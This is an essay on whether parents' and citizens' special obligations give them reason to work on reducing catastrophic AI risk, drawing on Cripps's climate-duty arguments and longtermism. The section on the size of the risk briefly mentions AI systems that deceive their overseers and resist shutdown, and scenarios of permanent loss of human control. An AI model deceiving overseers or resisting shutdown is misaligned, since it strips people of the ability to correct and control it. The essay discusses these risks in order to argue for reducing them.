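# Special obligations to family, community and country as reasons to reduce AI risk

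## Special obligations, partiality and the usual case for reducing AI risk

Special obligations are duties that a person owes to some people and not to everyone. Parents have them toward their children, friends toward their friends and, on many views, citizens toward their fellow citizens. Making a promise also creates one. Most people act on such duties every day without thinking about it or being asked to justify it. For example, parents get up at night for their own baby but not for the neighbours' baby.

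Defenders of the best-known case for making it a top priority to prevent disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI) rely little on special obligations. They count everyone's interests equally and put a lot of weight on the enormous number of people who might live in the distant future. Many people rarely or never reason that way, and mostly want to know whether their own children will be all right. Philosophers have written a great deal about what people owe to their own family, community and country and, more recently, about AI risk, but very little that connects the two subjects. To find out whether people who care most about their own have the same reason to worry about AI, we have to apply arguments from one subject to the other and check that they still work.

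### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Special Obligations* contrasts special obligations with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. If you know that someone has poisoned your neighbour's drink in a bar, you have to warn her because she is a person and could die. Anyone else who knew and was close enough to speak would have the same duty. But if you have promised a friend who gave up alcohol for Lent that you will remind him whenever he starts to drink, nobody else in the bar has to remind him, however well placed they are, because the duty comes from your promise. *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986), by Philip Pettit and Robert Goodin, traces special duties to an agent's identity, relationships or history. Some writers use "obligation" only for duties that people take on voluntarily, but Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, thinks the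 choice of word doesn't matter.

Partiality, a broader notion than special obligation, means giving some people's interests more weight than others' because of your relation to them, as when a father spends Saturday helping his daughter with fractions although the boy next door is further behind. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Most people think you may give a friend two units of happiness when you could have given a stranger five. Whether you must is a separate question, and it matters a lot for AI. If morality only ever permits partiality, a mother may put her own children's safety first, but being their mother doesn't oblige her to do anything about AI.

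Associative duties are special obligations that come from membership in a relationship or group, such as a family or a nation. A grown son who drives his mother to her hospital appointments is acting on one. Unlike a promise, it doesn't depend on his having agreed to it. Lange, drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, describes several ways in which such duties are stronger than general ones. You might have to risk drowning to save your own child, but not a stranger's. You may have to help your sister instead of a stranger whose need is more urgent. You might also be allowed to harm someone to get your child a badly needed benefit, when harming them to get a stranger the same benefit would be wrong. Anyone who thinks loyalty can justify putting foreigners at risk will rely on this last claim.

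An agent-relative reason is one whose content refers back to the person who has it. In the encyclopedia's example, Peter can buy Mary a dinner she would enjoy, and her enjoyment gives him a reason to buy it. Paul, who isn't her friend, would have the same reason if he could pay, so that reason is agent-neutral. But defenders of special obligations hold that Peter's friendship with Mary gives him a further reason, which Paul would lack even if he could pay. "Protect my child" is also agent-relative. Two parents who act on it have different aims, because each is protecting a different child. Such aims are usually compatible, but Thomas Nagel pointed out that if something is good for Jones and bad for Smith, the same kind of reason leads Jones to want it and Smith to want to stop it. Reasons to favor one's own country can set two countries against each other in the same way.

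Critics raise two standard objections to associative duties, and both look different when applied to AI. The voluntarist objection is that it's unreasonable to give people heavy duties they never accepted. This does little to weaken the argument from parents' duties, since most parents chose to have children, but it does more to weaken the argument from citizens' duties, since most citizens were simply born in their country. The distributive objection is that associative duties are unfair to outsiders. Lange imagines a society of A, B and C, in which A and B become close. They already enjoy the relationship, and now they also put each other ahead of C, who loses out whenever C's needs compete with theirs. That seems a fair worry about school places or inheritances. It has much less force against a parent who works to prevent a disaster that would kill everybody, because preventing it for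 A and B also means preventing it for C. But the objection applies fully if A and B make themselves safer by making C less safe.

### Why favour anyone?

If everyone matters equally, it is puzzling that a good person should treat some people much better than others. Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, sorts the answers into three views, which trace the reason for favouring someone to the agent's projects, the relationship, or the person favoured.

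On the projects view, reasons for partiality come from the agent's own life. Bernard Williams argued that some of a person's commitments, which he called ground projects, are part of who that person is and give their life meaning. A mother who had to weigh her daughter's interests equally with every stranger's would be giving up much of what makes her life hers. Williams also gave the most quoted example in this literature, in which a man can rescue only one of several people in danger, including his wife. Williams thought that if the man needs to reason that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many".

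The weakness of the projects view is that people can drop projects. As Lange notes, someone whose great passion is drumming does nothing wrong by giving it up, but it would be wrong for a father to abandon his daughter. One reply is that a relationship is a joint project, and joint projects can create duties. Another is that projects explain only what people may do, and something else explains what they must do. The view also has an awkward consequence that its defenders didn't have in mind. Building advanced AI is surely some engineers' ground project, so they could claim the same latitude as the mother.

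Defenders of the relationships view say that the relationship itself supplies the reason. Scheffler and Niko Kolodny hold that personal relationships are valuable for their own sake, and that this value explains why people have duties within them. Others make no claim about value and hold that relationships simply give people reasons. Keller objects that this misdescribes the experience, because a father running into a burning house is thinking about his daughter, not about being her father. According to Lange, Kolodny replies that the person can still be the focus of the valuing even though the relationship justifies it.

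Keller defends the individuals view. The father's reason comes from his daughter's value, and their relationship is what Keller's followers call an enabler, which explains why her value gives reasons to him in particular. This fits the burning house case very well. But every child has that kind of value, and Lange reports the complaint that the view comes close to denying that strangers have any claim on us, which is a much stronger position than saying their claim is weaker. The reviewer for Metapsychology was not convinced by Keller's solution. In *Justifying Partiality*, Errol Lord argues that all three views are partly true, and that facts about relationships and facts about individuals both help determine a reason's weight.

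If an AI disaster would kill a man's daughter, each of these views gives him reason to prevent it, because it would destroy the project at the centre of his life, end a valuable relationship and kill an irreplaceable person. The choice between the views matters more for larger groups, such as a country. Most citizens will never meet most of their compatriots, so it is hard to see how the value of particular individuals could justify favouring them. Someone who relies on the relationships view has to show that shared citizenship is a valuable relationship and not just a legal status. The projects view can extend to a country, and Lange notes that Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel have applied it to the political community that formed a person's identity, but then the strength of the duty seems to depend on how much a given citizen identifies with the country. Loyalty to country is therefore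 harder to justify than loyalty to one's children, yet people invoke it when they argue for building AI first.

### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can accept nearly everything people do for their families but hold that their special duties are just general duties, which fall to whoever is best placed to carry them out. Parents know what their children need, live with them and care enough to persist when it is hard, so the world goes better when each parent looks after their own. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that impartial principles, carefully applied, support the ordinary duties of family and friendship. He added that people who stifled their natural affections would have little left from which to develop a wider benevolence. Goodin has similarly explained duties to compatriots as a division of labour among states. *The special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner,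 2023) explores how far an impartial utilitarian can accommodate partiality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this yields only "derivatively" special obligations. If you could give your friend some amount of good, or give a stranger very slightly more, and nothing else were at stake, then on the sceptic's view you ought to help the stranger, and the friendship wouldn't count against doing so at all. Peter Railton tried to soften this result by arguing that a sensible consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results alone) would cultivate lasting dispositions to favour loved ones, because people who calculate every time can't have loving relationships. But as Richard Arneson observed, a person with those dispositions will sometimes act wrongly by the consequentialist's own standard. This seems an odd account of friendship, since it implies that friends regularly do wrong without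 being to blame for it.

The sceptic and the believer agree that parents should feed their children, but they disagree about whether parents have a special reason to protect them from AI risk. The sceptic assigns responsibility for a child to the parent because the parent is well placed to help, and a parent isn't well placed to help against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control. What parents know about their own child, such as a nut allergy, is no use against these threats. Engineers, executives and legislators can do something about them, and can do it for every child equally. So if the sceptic is right, the parent has no special duty here, only the general duty to help. If special obligations are genuine, the parent still has a reason of their own to act, even though others are better placed to do so, much as you still have a reason to help a friend who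 has a richer acquaintance.

Lange thinks the debate has reached an impasse. Believers argue that people who act out of love aren't systematically mistaken about their reasons, and sceptics deny that a person's motive has to match the justification. The sceptics' account does seem right for lifeguards and doctors on call, whose duties pass to somebody else when the shift ends. It is much less convincing for parents, because a father doesn't stop having special reasons to help his son when someone more competent arrives. A case for reducing AI risk that starts from family depends on those special reasons persisting even when more competent people can help.

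### The longtermist argument, step by step

The usual case for putting AI risk first combines two ideas. Impartial aggregation means adding up everyone's gains and losses with equal weight and acting on the total. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, lay out the standard case and name AI among the extinction risks. With its assumptions spelled out, and with a note on what a partialist can do without, it goes roughly like this:

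1. A person's well-being counts the same whoever they are and whenever they live. (A partialist can drop this.)
2. If humanity survives, a vast number of people may still be to come. (A partialist can drop this.)
3. It is better that those people live good lives than that they never exist. (A partialist can drop this.)
4. Advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control away from humanity. (A partialist needs a version of this, with a closer date.)
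5. People alive today can make that less likely. (A partialist needs this.)
6. If humanity gets through the present danger, the yearly risk of extinction will fall to a very low level, so that surviving now buys a long future. (A partialist can drop this.)
7. People have a weighty duty to do good, and the more good is at stake the weightier the reason. (A partialist puts special obligations here instead.)
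8. So reducing the risk from AI is among the most important things that anyone can do.

Several of these steps are contested even among people with no special interest in families. Schmidt and Barrett point out that some views in population ethics contradict step 3. They also describe step 6, which philosophers call the "time of perils" hypothesis, as controversial, since reducing the risk this century achieves little in the long run if something else destroys humanity in the next.

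The large numbers in the argument come mostly from step 2. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites an estimate of 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species (10,000 centuries at 10 billion lives per century). The figure is 10^36 if humans settle the Milky Way, and 10^45 with conscious digital beings. Even a 0.01% credence in the 10^36 scenario adds 10^32 lives to the expected total.

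A partialist who counts only the eight billion or so people now alive gives up most of the expected benefit of reducing extinction risk. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 of them in expectation, compared with 100 million future lives on the smallest of those estimates. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that antimalarial bednets save a life for around $4,000, so saving as many lives with bednets would cost $32 million on the first count and $400 billion on the second. The $32 million figure is still large for a one-in-a-million change, but it no longer makes reducing extinction risk far more valuable than every other cause. If the partialist counts only one household, the expected number of lives saved is too small to support the argument, and whatever force the argument has must come from the strength of the duty.

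Someone can set aside the value of the vast future without being a partialist. They can hold a person-affecting view, on which only people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count morally, and still care equally about all of those people. They then have good reason to worry about an event that could kill eight billion people, without appealing to family. Special obligations have to add something to this case, either a stronger reason or a reason for people who are unmoved by impartial totals.

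Philosophers usually cite partiality as an objection to impartial arguments, such as the longtermist case for reducing AI risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes special obligations as a basis for objecting to consequentialism, and it is easy to object to longtermism in the same way, since a mother with a sick child doesn't owe her savings to people who might live in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill try to answer objections of this general kind by arguing that any plausible non-consequentialist theory leads to a similar conclusion about what people ought to do. Schmidt and Barrett mention a more technical challenge from Andreas Mogensen, who uses agent-relative reasons to justify giving later people's well-being somewhat less weight, but they judge the resulting discount too small to threaten longtermism. The objection about the mother assumes that looking after one's own and guarding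 the future compete for the same money and time. If the danger from AI is expected within her child's lifetime, she may be doing both at once by working to reduce it. Her partiality is then no objection to working on AI risk, though it remains an objection to the longtermist's reasons for doing so.

### How large is the risk?

An AI catastrophe here means an event, caused by advanced AI or its misuse, that kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists routes that include people using AI to design biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as Fortune (2026) reported. He was concerned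 about future systems that can improve themselves and called the risk from current models low, according to The State of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has said 10% to 20%. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) includes higher figures, such as about 50%, with no date attached, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In a large survey, AI researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

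These are considered guesses, and people who lead safety teams at AI companies aren't a random sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful to somebody thinking about their own family, because it surveys a panel of AI experts about a less extreme event, one involving AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance of such an event at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. Because at least a tenth of the population dies in such an event, a 5% chance of one by 2050 means that someone who faces the same danger as everyone else has at least a 0.5% chance, or 1 in 200, of dying in it by then, when a child now starting school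 will be about thirty.

Vermeer argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing extinction would be harder than many people assume. This is a serious problem for longtermists, who see extinction as the loss of the entire future and a terrible disaster short of it as a setback. The distinction matters less to a parent, because a disaster that spares nine people in ten can still kill their child. But the parent's reason to reduce AI risk depends on the danger coming soon. A longtermist can be just as troubled by a catastrophe in 2200, which would mean almost nothing to somebody who cares only about people alive now.

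Do duties to one's own children, relatives, neighbours and compatriots give a private person or a government reason to make reducing AI risk a priority? Could the same duties also support racing, which means developing advanced AI faster than safety alone would recommend to get it before a rival? *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories say that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A government that fears domination by a rival state with better AI may see keeping up as a duty to its own citizens, and may accept some risk of catastrophe to those same citizens to fulfil it.

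## What parents owe children who cannot be sheltered one by one

Some parents already worry about AI mainly because of their children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother who had just dropped her children off at elementary school and was walking home when she saw AI insiders' warnings of human extinction on social media and stopped suddenly.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make today's AI possible, has publicly given his family as a reason to reduce AI risk. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalled that he had read books about AI safety but didn't take the arguments seriously until he started thinking about his children's future. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar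 mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails and with his children and grandchild in the car, and said he acted out of love for them and for "all the children". He told employees of the leading AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he had found it "unbearable" to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance.

Bengio's love for his family explains what he did, but it doesn't settle whether other parents have a duty to do something similar. The closest worked-out argument that they do is about climate change. In *Do parents have a special duty to mitigate climate change?* (2017), Elizabeth Cripps, a political theorist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that parents owe it to their own children to organise against climate change, on top of whatever everybody owes to everybody. She also rejects the most obvious argument for this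 conclusion, for a reason that matters a great deal for AI.

### Where a parent's duty comes from

Philosophers have two main accounts of how people acquire duties to their children. On the causal account, parents have to protect their children from harms such as hunger, illness and drowning because they brought into the world someone vulnerable to them. This easily explains why a man who fathers a child and leaves still owes the child something. On the voluntarist account, people acquire the duties by committing themselves, perhaps tacitly, to bring up a child, which easily explains the duties of adoptive parents. Cripps stays neutral between the two for nearly all of her paper.

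She assumes from the start that sceptics about special obligations are wrong about parents. She doesn't argue for this, so a reader who agrees with the sceptics has no reason to accept what follows.

Parents who had a baby in 2012 may have to take on the AI industry even though they never agreed to that. Cripps answers this kind of objection with an example. Joe has promised to play tennis with Sam, but Sam's bicycle breaks and he can't get to the court. Joe wouldn't normally have to drive over and fetch him, but he may well have to if he made the promise as part of a larger commitment to help Sam turn his life around. On the voluntarist account, parents have made the larger kind of commitment, and when circumstances change it can require things they didn't foresee. On the causal account, it doesn't matter what the parents had in mind, only what the child is vulnerable to. AI companies are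 creating this danger and deserve more of the blame, but parents can still have a duty to protect their children from it, just as a mother has to vaccinate her son against a virus she didn't create.

### The conditions of an adult life

Most people accept that parents must feed and house their children and prepare them for adulthood. Cripps adds that parents must look after the background conditions their children will live in as adults, so that the children have a secure chance of health, close relationships and running their own lives.

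Cripps reaches this conclusion by asking what the uncontroversial duties would be worth without the extra duty. A father who could feed his starving child but offers her only hugs and bedtime stories is making a mockery of caring for her. So is a father who carefully educates his daughter for a future in which she will starve, when he could have prevented it. Or suppose that a dangerous disease is likely to strike a child at the age of 40 unless she takes a harmless drug at the age of six. Plainly her parents should give her the drug, although she will have been an adult for decades when she needs its protection. Cripps returned to the theme in her 2023 book *Parenting on Earth*. In its review, EducationWorld compares ignoring climate change while caring for one's children in other ways to reading them a bedtime story in a burning house.

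The duty requires parents to do only what is possible and necessary, and a task isn't necessary if someone else is already doing it. If schools vaccinate every pupil, a parent need only let her child take part. Otherwise, she has to pay a private doctor if she can afford one, or work with other parents to change the system. Cripps can accept that the main responsibility belongs to the state. If the state fails, the responsibility falls to citizens, and if citizens in general fail, parents still have their own special reason to persevere. Monash Lens' *What makes a good parent?* finds the same reasoning in her book, where governments' failure to deal with climate change adds to what parents have to do.

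It's hard to argue that someone else already has AI risk under control. Axios reported that Hubinger has said Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate adequately in time. If they are right, parents can't leave AI risk to the people who ought to be handling it. If governments did set up effective safeguards, parents would have much less to do.

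### From each parent's duty to a shared one

No parent can prevent an AI catastrophe alone, just as no parent can stop climate change alone. Philosophers generally accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so parents might seem to have no duty to prevent such a catastrophe.

Cripps answers with a story. Several fathers and their children spend years stranded in a place without schools. None of the fathers knows enough to educate his child by himself, but they know different things and could teach all the children between them. The argument then goes like this:

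1. Each father owes his own child an education.
2. None of them can provide it alone.
3. Together they could, at a reasonable cost to each.
4. So no father can excuse himself by saying "I can't" until he has at least tried to get the others to cooperate.
5. So each father owes it to his own child to try, and to do his part if the others agree.

This is a shared duty, which several people hold, to organise for an end that none of them can secure alone. Organising can be as loose as people acting separately while knowing what their actions add up to, or as formal as a body with officers and a budget. Robert Goodin and Henry Shue, among others, had already argued that well-off people must organise to protect the vulnerable. But their argument starts from a general duty, which the well-off have because they could do a lot of good by cooperating, with little sacrifice from each. Cripps starts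 from what one father owes his own daughter. He owes her an education that includes reading, which another father will teach her, and that is why he teaches arithmetic to everyone's children.

So people with purely partial motives can end up with a duty to do something that benefits everyone. This also makes sense of Bengio's move from his own children to all children.

The stranded fathers have two advantages over parents worried about AI. Everyone notices if the father who knows arithmetic stays in bed, but no one would notice if one parent among millions did nothing. How much one person can change the odds is a serious problem in its own right. The fathers also know that lessons work, while parents can't be nearly as confident that a political campaign would make AI safe. But on Cripps's account, parents can't claim the task is impossible before anyone has made a proper attempt, and that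 is enough to give them a duty to try.

### Why the obvious argument fails for climate change

Cripps rejects what she calls the Children's Interests Argument for a parental duty to fight climate change. The argument is that climate change threatens the health, lives and communities of today's children, that parents have to protect these things, and that they can do so only by acting together. Cripps objects that many parents could protect their own children in other ways.

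Cripps first considers mitigation, or cutting the emissions that cause warming. Parents would owe this to their children only if it were necessary to keep them safe, and for many children it isn't. She cites a 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that adaptation (flood defences, for example) could keep serious health effects in Europe and North America at or below "medium risk" until well into the second half of the century. Emissions cuts would also take several decades to have much effect. She accepts that mitigation would improve these children's prospects in later life, but they could have reasonably secure lives without it.

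Some parents, then, have to organise for adaptation, but again there are many exceptions. Parents in the poorest and most exposed places couldn't afford adaptation without serious sacrifice, even by pooling their money. Some rich countries may already have enough adaptation under way. Very rich parents can pay for their children to live somewhere that escapes the worst effects, which may well be easier for them than campaigning for sea walls. Cripps can therefore conclude only that parents have to protect their children from climate change, and that this sometimes means organising locally or nationally.

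This result is uncomfortable because the families with the most money and influence would have the least reason to use them to help anyone else.

### Where there is no private refuge

Cripps doesn't apply her argument to AI. The application that follows is new, and she might not accept it.

If advanced AI kills everyone, no parent can save a child through wealth or by moving to a safer country. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore necessary to keep each child alive, a condition that climate mitigation didn't meet. Much the same is true if humanity permanently loses control. A rich family might live comfortably for as long as the AI systems in charge left it alone, but its children would have no secure chance of running their own lives. Cripps's objection therefore doesn't apply to these outcomes, and the argument she rejects as too quick for climate change succeeds for them.

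However, this argument holds only for outcomes like these. An AI catastrophe could also kill only part of humanity, and in that case money may help. If someone uses AI to design a virus, a family with a remote house and a year's supply of food will probably do better than a family in a city flat. The 1 in 200 chance of death worked out earlier applies only to a child who faces the same danger as everyone else, and rich parents can try to reduce their own child's risk. I doubt they could reduce it by much, or for long, since the children in the remote house will eventually need a hospital. Cripps makes a related point about grandchildren, whose parents can't assume that a society in crisis will keep letting some families protect themselves at others' expense.

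Her objection still fully applies to lesser harms. If AI takes over most office work, wealthy parents can leave their children shares and a house. If criminals use AI to shut down the local hospital's computers, wealthy parents can drive to another hospital. Parents who can't afford such things are like the parents who need a sea wall. They have reason to organise, but for better unemployment insurance or hospital security in their own country rather than for control of advanced AI.

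Cripps writes mostly about harms that scientists expect, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. In a footnote, she considers runaway climate change, which is less likely than the usual projections but would be far worse. She says that if parents must insure their children against even fairly small risks of catastrophe, the shared duty follows. She thinks this idea has potential but doesn't develop it. Anyone who makes the argument about AI has to, because the whole case depends on it.

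Parents plausibly owe their children protection even from harms that are unlikely to happen. They fasten their children's seat belts for every trip, although hardly any trip ends in a crash. Cripps also holds that people who live with a serious risk they can't escape are already worse off, even if the harm never happens. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio spoke again of his children and said that he couldn't sit and watch while there was "even a 1% chance that we all die". As a general rule for parents, refusing to accept any risk of death would be too strict. Parents drive their children to swimming lessons, which carries some risk of death, because the children benefit and the risk is small. A more plausible rule is that parents have more reason to act the likelier and worse the danger is, and the less they must give up to reduce it. By that standard, a 1% chance that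 everyone dies is very large, but how much reason parents have to act also depends heavily on whether they can do anything about it.

Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is roughly right. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure himself, says that anyone who does so is making a wild guess. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems it covered couldn't cause humanity to lose control, so the worry is mostly about their successors. This disagreement doesn't allow parents to treat the risk as zero, just as they wouldn't drive their children in a car if one mechanic said the brakes were about to fail and another said they were fine.

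Disagreement among experts does affect which parents we can blame. Cripps excuses parents who can't get accurate information about climate change, but not most climate change deniers, because the facts have been widely available since at least 1990. Experts don't agree about AI risk the way they do about climate change. A father who reads LeCun and decides that there are better things to worry about may be mistaken, but he is harder to blame than someone who denies that the planet is warming.

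### What a safe child could still lose

Cripps finds that the obvious argument gives little support to climate mitigation, then asks how a global disaster could damage the lives of children who are safe from it. She gives two answers, one about the children's future families and one about injustice. Only the second depends on concern for strangers.

Most people's lives go badly if their children's lives do. A woman whose son becomes seriously ill suffers a harm that no compensation can make up for. So parents can't secure a good life for their daughter without giving some protection to the children she may have. Private shelter is a much less convincing answer over this longer period. By 2080–2100, when the children of today's children may be in early or middle adulthood, warming of around four degrees would bring serious health risks that even rich countries could only partly contain by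 adapting. Mitigation therefore becomes necessary, and parents owe it to their daughter because of what her children's suffering would do to her. Cripps also defends duties owed directly to remoter descendants, but this is a separate and more speculative argument.

Cripps argues that for very many people the chance to be a parent is central to the life they want, and that parents can't assume their daughter will be an exception. So even though she may never have children, and having them would be her own choice, her parents would be failing her if they could have spared her a choice between having no children and having children who are liable to suffer terribly, but didn't.

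The other argument begins with the competing reasons we have to pursue our own interests, to help those close to us, and to prevent the severe suffering of strangers. Cripps describes a woman whose brother has a genetic condition that will slowly incapacitate him. However much time and money she gives to preparing for his care, she will have reason to give more, always at the expense of the rest of her life. In a radically unjust world, where great numbers of people lack the minimum for a decent life, everyone with a conscience is in a position like hers. However much you do for the destitute, you could do more, but only by taking from your own children or yourself. Some people find this very hard to live with. Parents can't know whether their child will be one of them, so they should try to spare their child such a world. Cripps, in *Justice, integrity and moral community* (2017), gives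 the example of a child of slave owners who grows up committed to slavery and dependent on it, and only later sees that it is wrong.

Cripps acknowledges that this argument, unlike her others, would fail if people had no duties of justice to strangers. That makes it less useful in a case for reducing AI risk based only on loyalty to family. The argument also depends on a psychological claim that many comfortable people seem to disprove.

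How much of this applies to AI depends on how quickly the catastrophe comes. If AI kills everyone within a week, the argument from injustice no longer applies, because the daughter won't live to agonise over how much to give to the poor. She also won't spend years watching her own children suffer. She loses the chance to have children, but she loses everything else too, and her parents already had reason enough to prevent her death.

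One part of the argument about future children holds even then, because it applies before the catastrophe. A woman of 28 who wants a baby and takes the warnings about AI seriously has to choose between giving up something central to her life and exposing a child to a serious risk of early death. She faces that choice now, whether or not the catastrophe ever happens. Cripps thinks parents should spare their children this kind of choice if they can.

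Both arguments are strongest if AI does its damage slowly. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. A well-connected family might prosper under such a regime. The parents could keep their son out of poverty, but they couldn't guarantee his children's freedom, and if he had a conscience he would spend his life among people he could never help enough. The same is true of a world in which a few families live off AI companies' profits while most people have no income. In these cases rich parents could use their money to escape the Children's Interests Argument, so it matters that Cripps's other arguments still apply to them. The argument from injustice is weaker if humans of every class have lost control for good, because it assumes that one person could always do more for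 another, and powerless people can't do much.

### What the duty costs

Cripps thinks there are limits to what parents must do. There has to be some scheme that spreads the burden so that no participant's share is unreasonable, and nobody has to take on an unreasonable burden in trying to set it up. She leaves open what counts as unreasonable, though she thinks parents probably have to bear more for their children than people in general do for strangers. Very poor parents are exempt, and people caring for someone who is seriously ill may be too. She also worries that, as things stand, much of the work would fall to mothers.

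She cites estimates that cutting emissions and moving towards infrastructure that can withstand a changing climate would cost 1–2% of national income, and concludes that most affluent parents could do far more than they do now. A comparable estimate for AI would have to include the delay to benefits such as new medicines if development slowed down. Parents themselves would mostly have to give time.

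Cripps warns that a parent could become so absorbed in collective projects for her child's benefit that she spends no time with the child, like Mrs Jellyby, the campaigner in Dickens's *Bleak House* who neglects her family for good causes. If anything, this danger is greater with AI. Suppose a father believes that his six-year-old may have only ten years left, and he spends most of them at meetings. He won't get those years back even if the campaign succeeds, and if it fails, he will have missed most of the time she had left. Bengio told Wiblin that he spends essentially all his working time on AI safety and policy, but he is a grandfather with very rare expertise, and few parents of small children are in his position.

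### What the duty asks in practice

Cripps suggests two main ways for parents to act on climate change: joining a movement whose members cut their own emissions or invest in adaptation, and putting pressure on governments. The first has no good equivalent for AI. A family that flies less emits less, and according to EducationWorld's account of Cripps's book, such changes can also influence companies, governments and friends. Cancelling a chatbot subscription, however, costs an AI company only a few dollars a month. Parents who work for one of these companies are an exception, since they may be adding to the danger every day. Bengio urges employees who put safety first to leave, but grants that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have information and resources that the public lacks.

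For everyone else the obvious route is political. Parents can vote with AI in mind, write to their representatives and persuade other parents to do the same. Cripps points to Mumsnet, a British online forum for parents, as a network that already has political influence. She adds that parents can fulfil the duty by joining an existing campaign, even one that isn't limited to parents, if that would achieve the most. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, is one such effort. Its endorsers include Parents RISE!, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and the campaign group Pause AI. Signing a declaration takes about a minute, though, so a parent could reasonably do more.

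Many parents will do nothing and benefit anyway if the others succeed. Cripps admits that this is unfair, but a mother who acts for her own son's sake can't justify stopping to him by saying that the neighbours weren't helping. Free-riding matters more when it would make the plan fail or leave its few supporters with huge burdens. Cripps says parents should then pick a different plan, such as promoting political change instead of changing their own habits. For AI, this is a reason to prefer laws to boycotts, since a company has to obey a law whether or not its customers care.

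Parents might also owe their children some honesty about AI risk. In her other 2017 paper, Cripps argues that parents who take their own climate duties seriously should teach their children about climate change and help them respond to it, as part of respecting them as future moral agents. She doesn't recommend showing pictures of drought victims to a three-year-old. By the same reasoning, a small child doesn't need to hear anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, but a seventeen-year-old choosing what to study can reasonably expect her parents to tell her what they think about the risk.

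Cripps doesn't say how parents should act all things considered, because she doesn't compare this duty with their other duties of justice. Her reasoning therefore supports only a duty to do a reasonable share, not a duty to put AI risk ahead of everything else. For most parents, that probably means voting and giving some money and an occasional evening, rather than changing careers.

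## How little one person's efforts change the odds for their own family

If a mother spends an evening at a campaign meeting about AI risk, her attendance will almost certainly not determine whether AI kills her son. At best she makes a catastrophe very slightly less likely for everybody, and he is one of eight billion people who benefit. The benefit to him alone may be too small to justify even an occasional evening. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes an earlier paper by Matheny, who called extinction risks market failures because an individual who invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit.

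This objection holds even if the catastrophe is likely. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on an online forum for people who try to do as much good as they can, explains why with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't do what he promises. Similarly, a parent can hear that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone without learning whether she can do anything to reduce the danger to her son.

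### One in a billion

Suppose, purely for illustration, that some effort lowers the probability of AI killing everyone by one in a billion. Greaves and MacAskill think it reasonable to give at least a one-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an AI catastrophe. If smaller sums work in proportion, a one-in-a-billion reduction costs $100,000. What that buys depends on whom the donor counts:

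| People counted | Number | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children | 2 | 0.000000002 | $50 trillion |
| Relatives and friends | 100 | 0.0000001 | $1 trillion |
| A town | 100,000 | 0.0001 | $1 billion |
| Americans | 340 million | 0.34 | about $290,000 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 8 | $12,500 |

Parents already take precautions that do far more for their children. Child safety seats saved 408 lives in 2019, according to a US government estimate reported in Woods's *Child safety*. There were 59.7 million Americans aged 14 or under in 2024, according to *Children* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. That is about 7 lives a year per million children, which understates the benefit to a child who uses a seat, since most older children don't. A year of car seats therefore protects two children nearly 7,000 times as much as the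 $100,000 does. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers your risk of dying by about one in a billion. People do wear one for drives that short, but putting it on takes a second and costs nothing.

So a parent who counts only her own children has no good reason to give the $100,000, or even a small part of it. Counting her relatives, her friends and her whole town as well barely changes this, because she would still be paying $1 billion for each neighbour's life. But if she feels a strong duty to all 340 million Americans, she would be paying about $290,000 per life. That is a good price, and governments of rich countries routinely pay much more to prevent a death.

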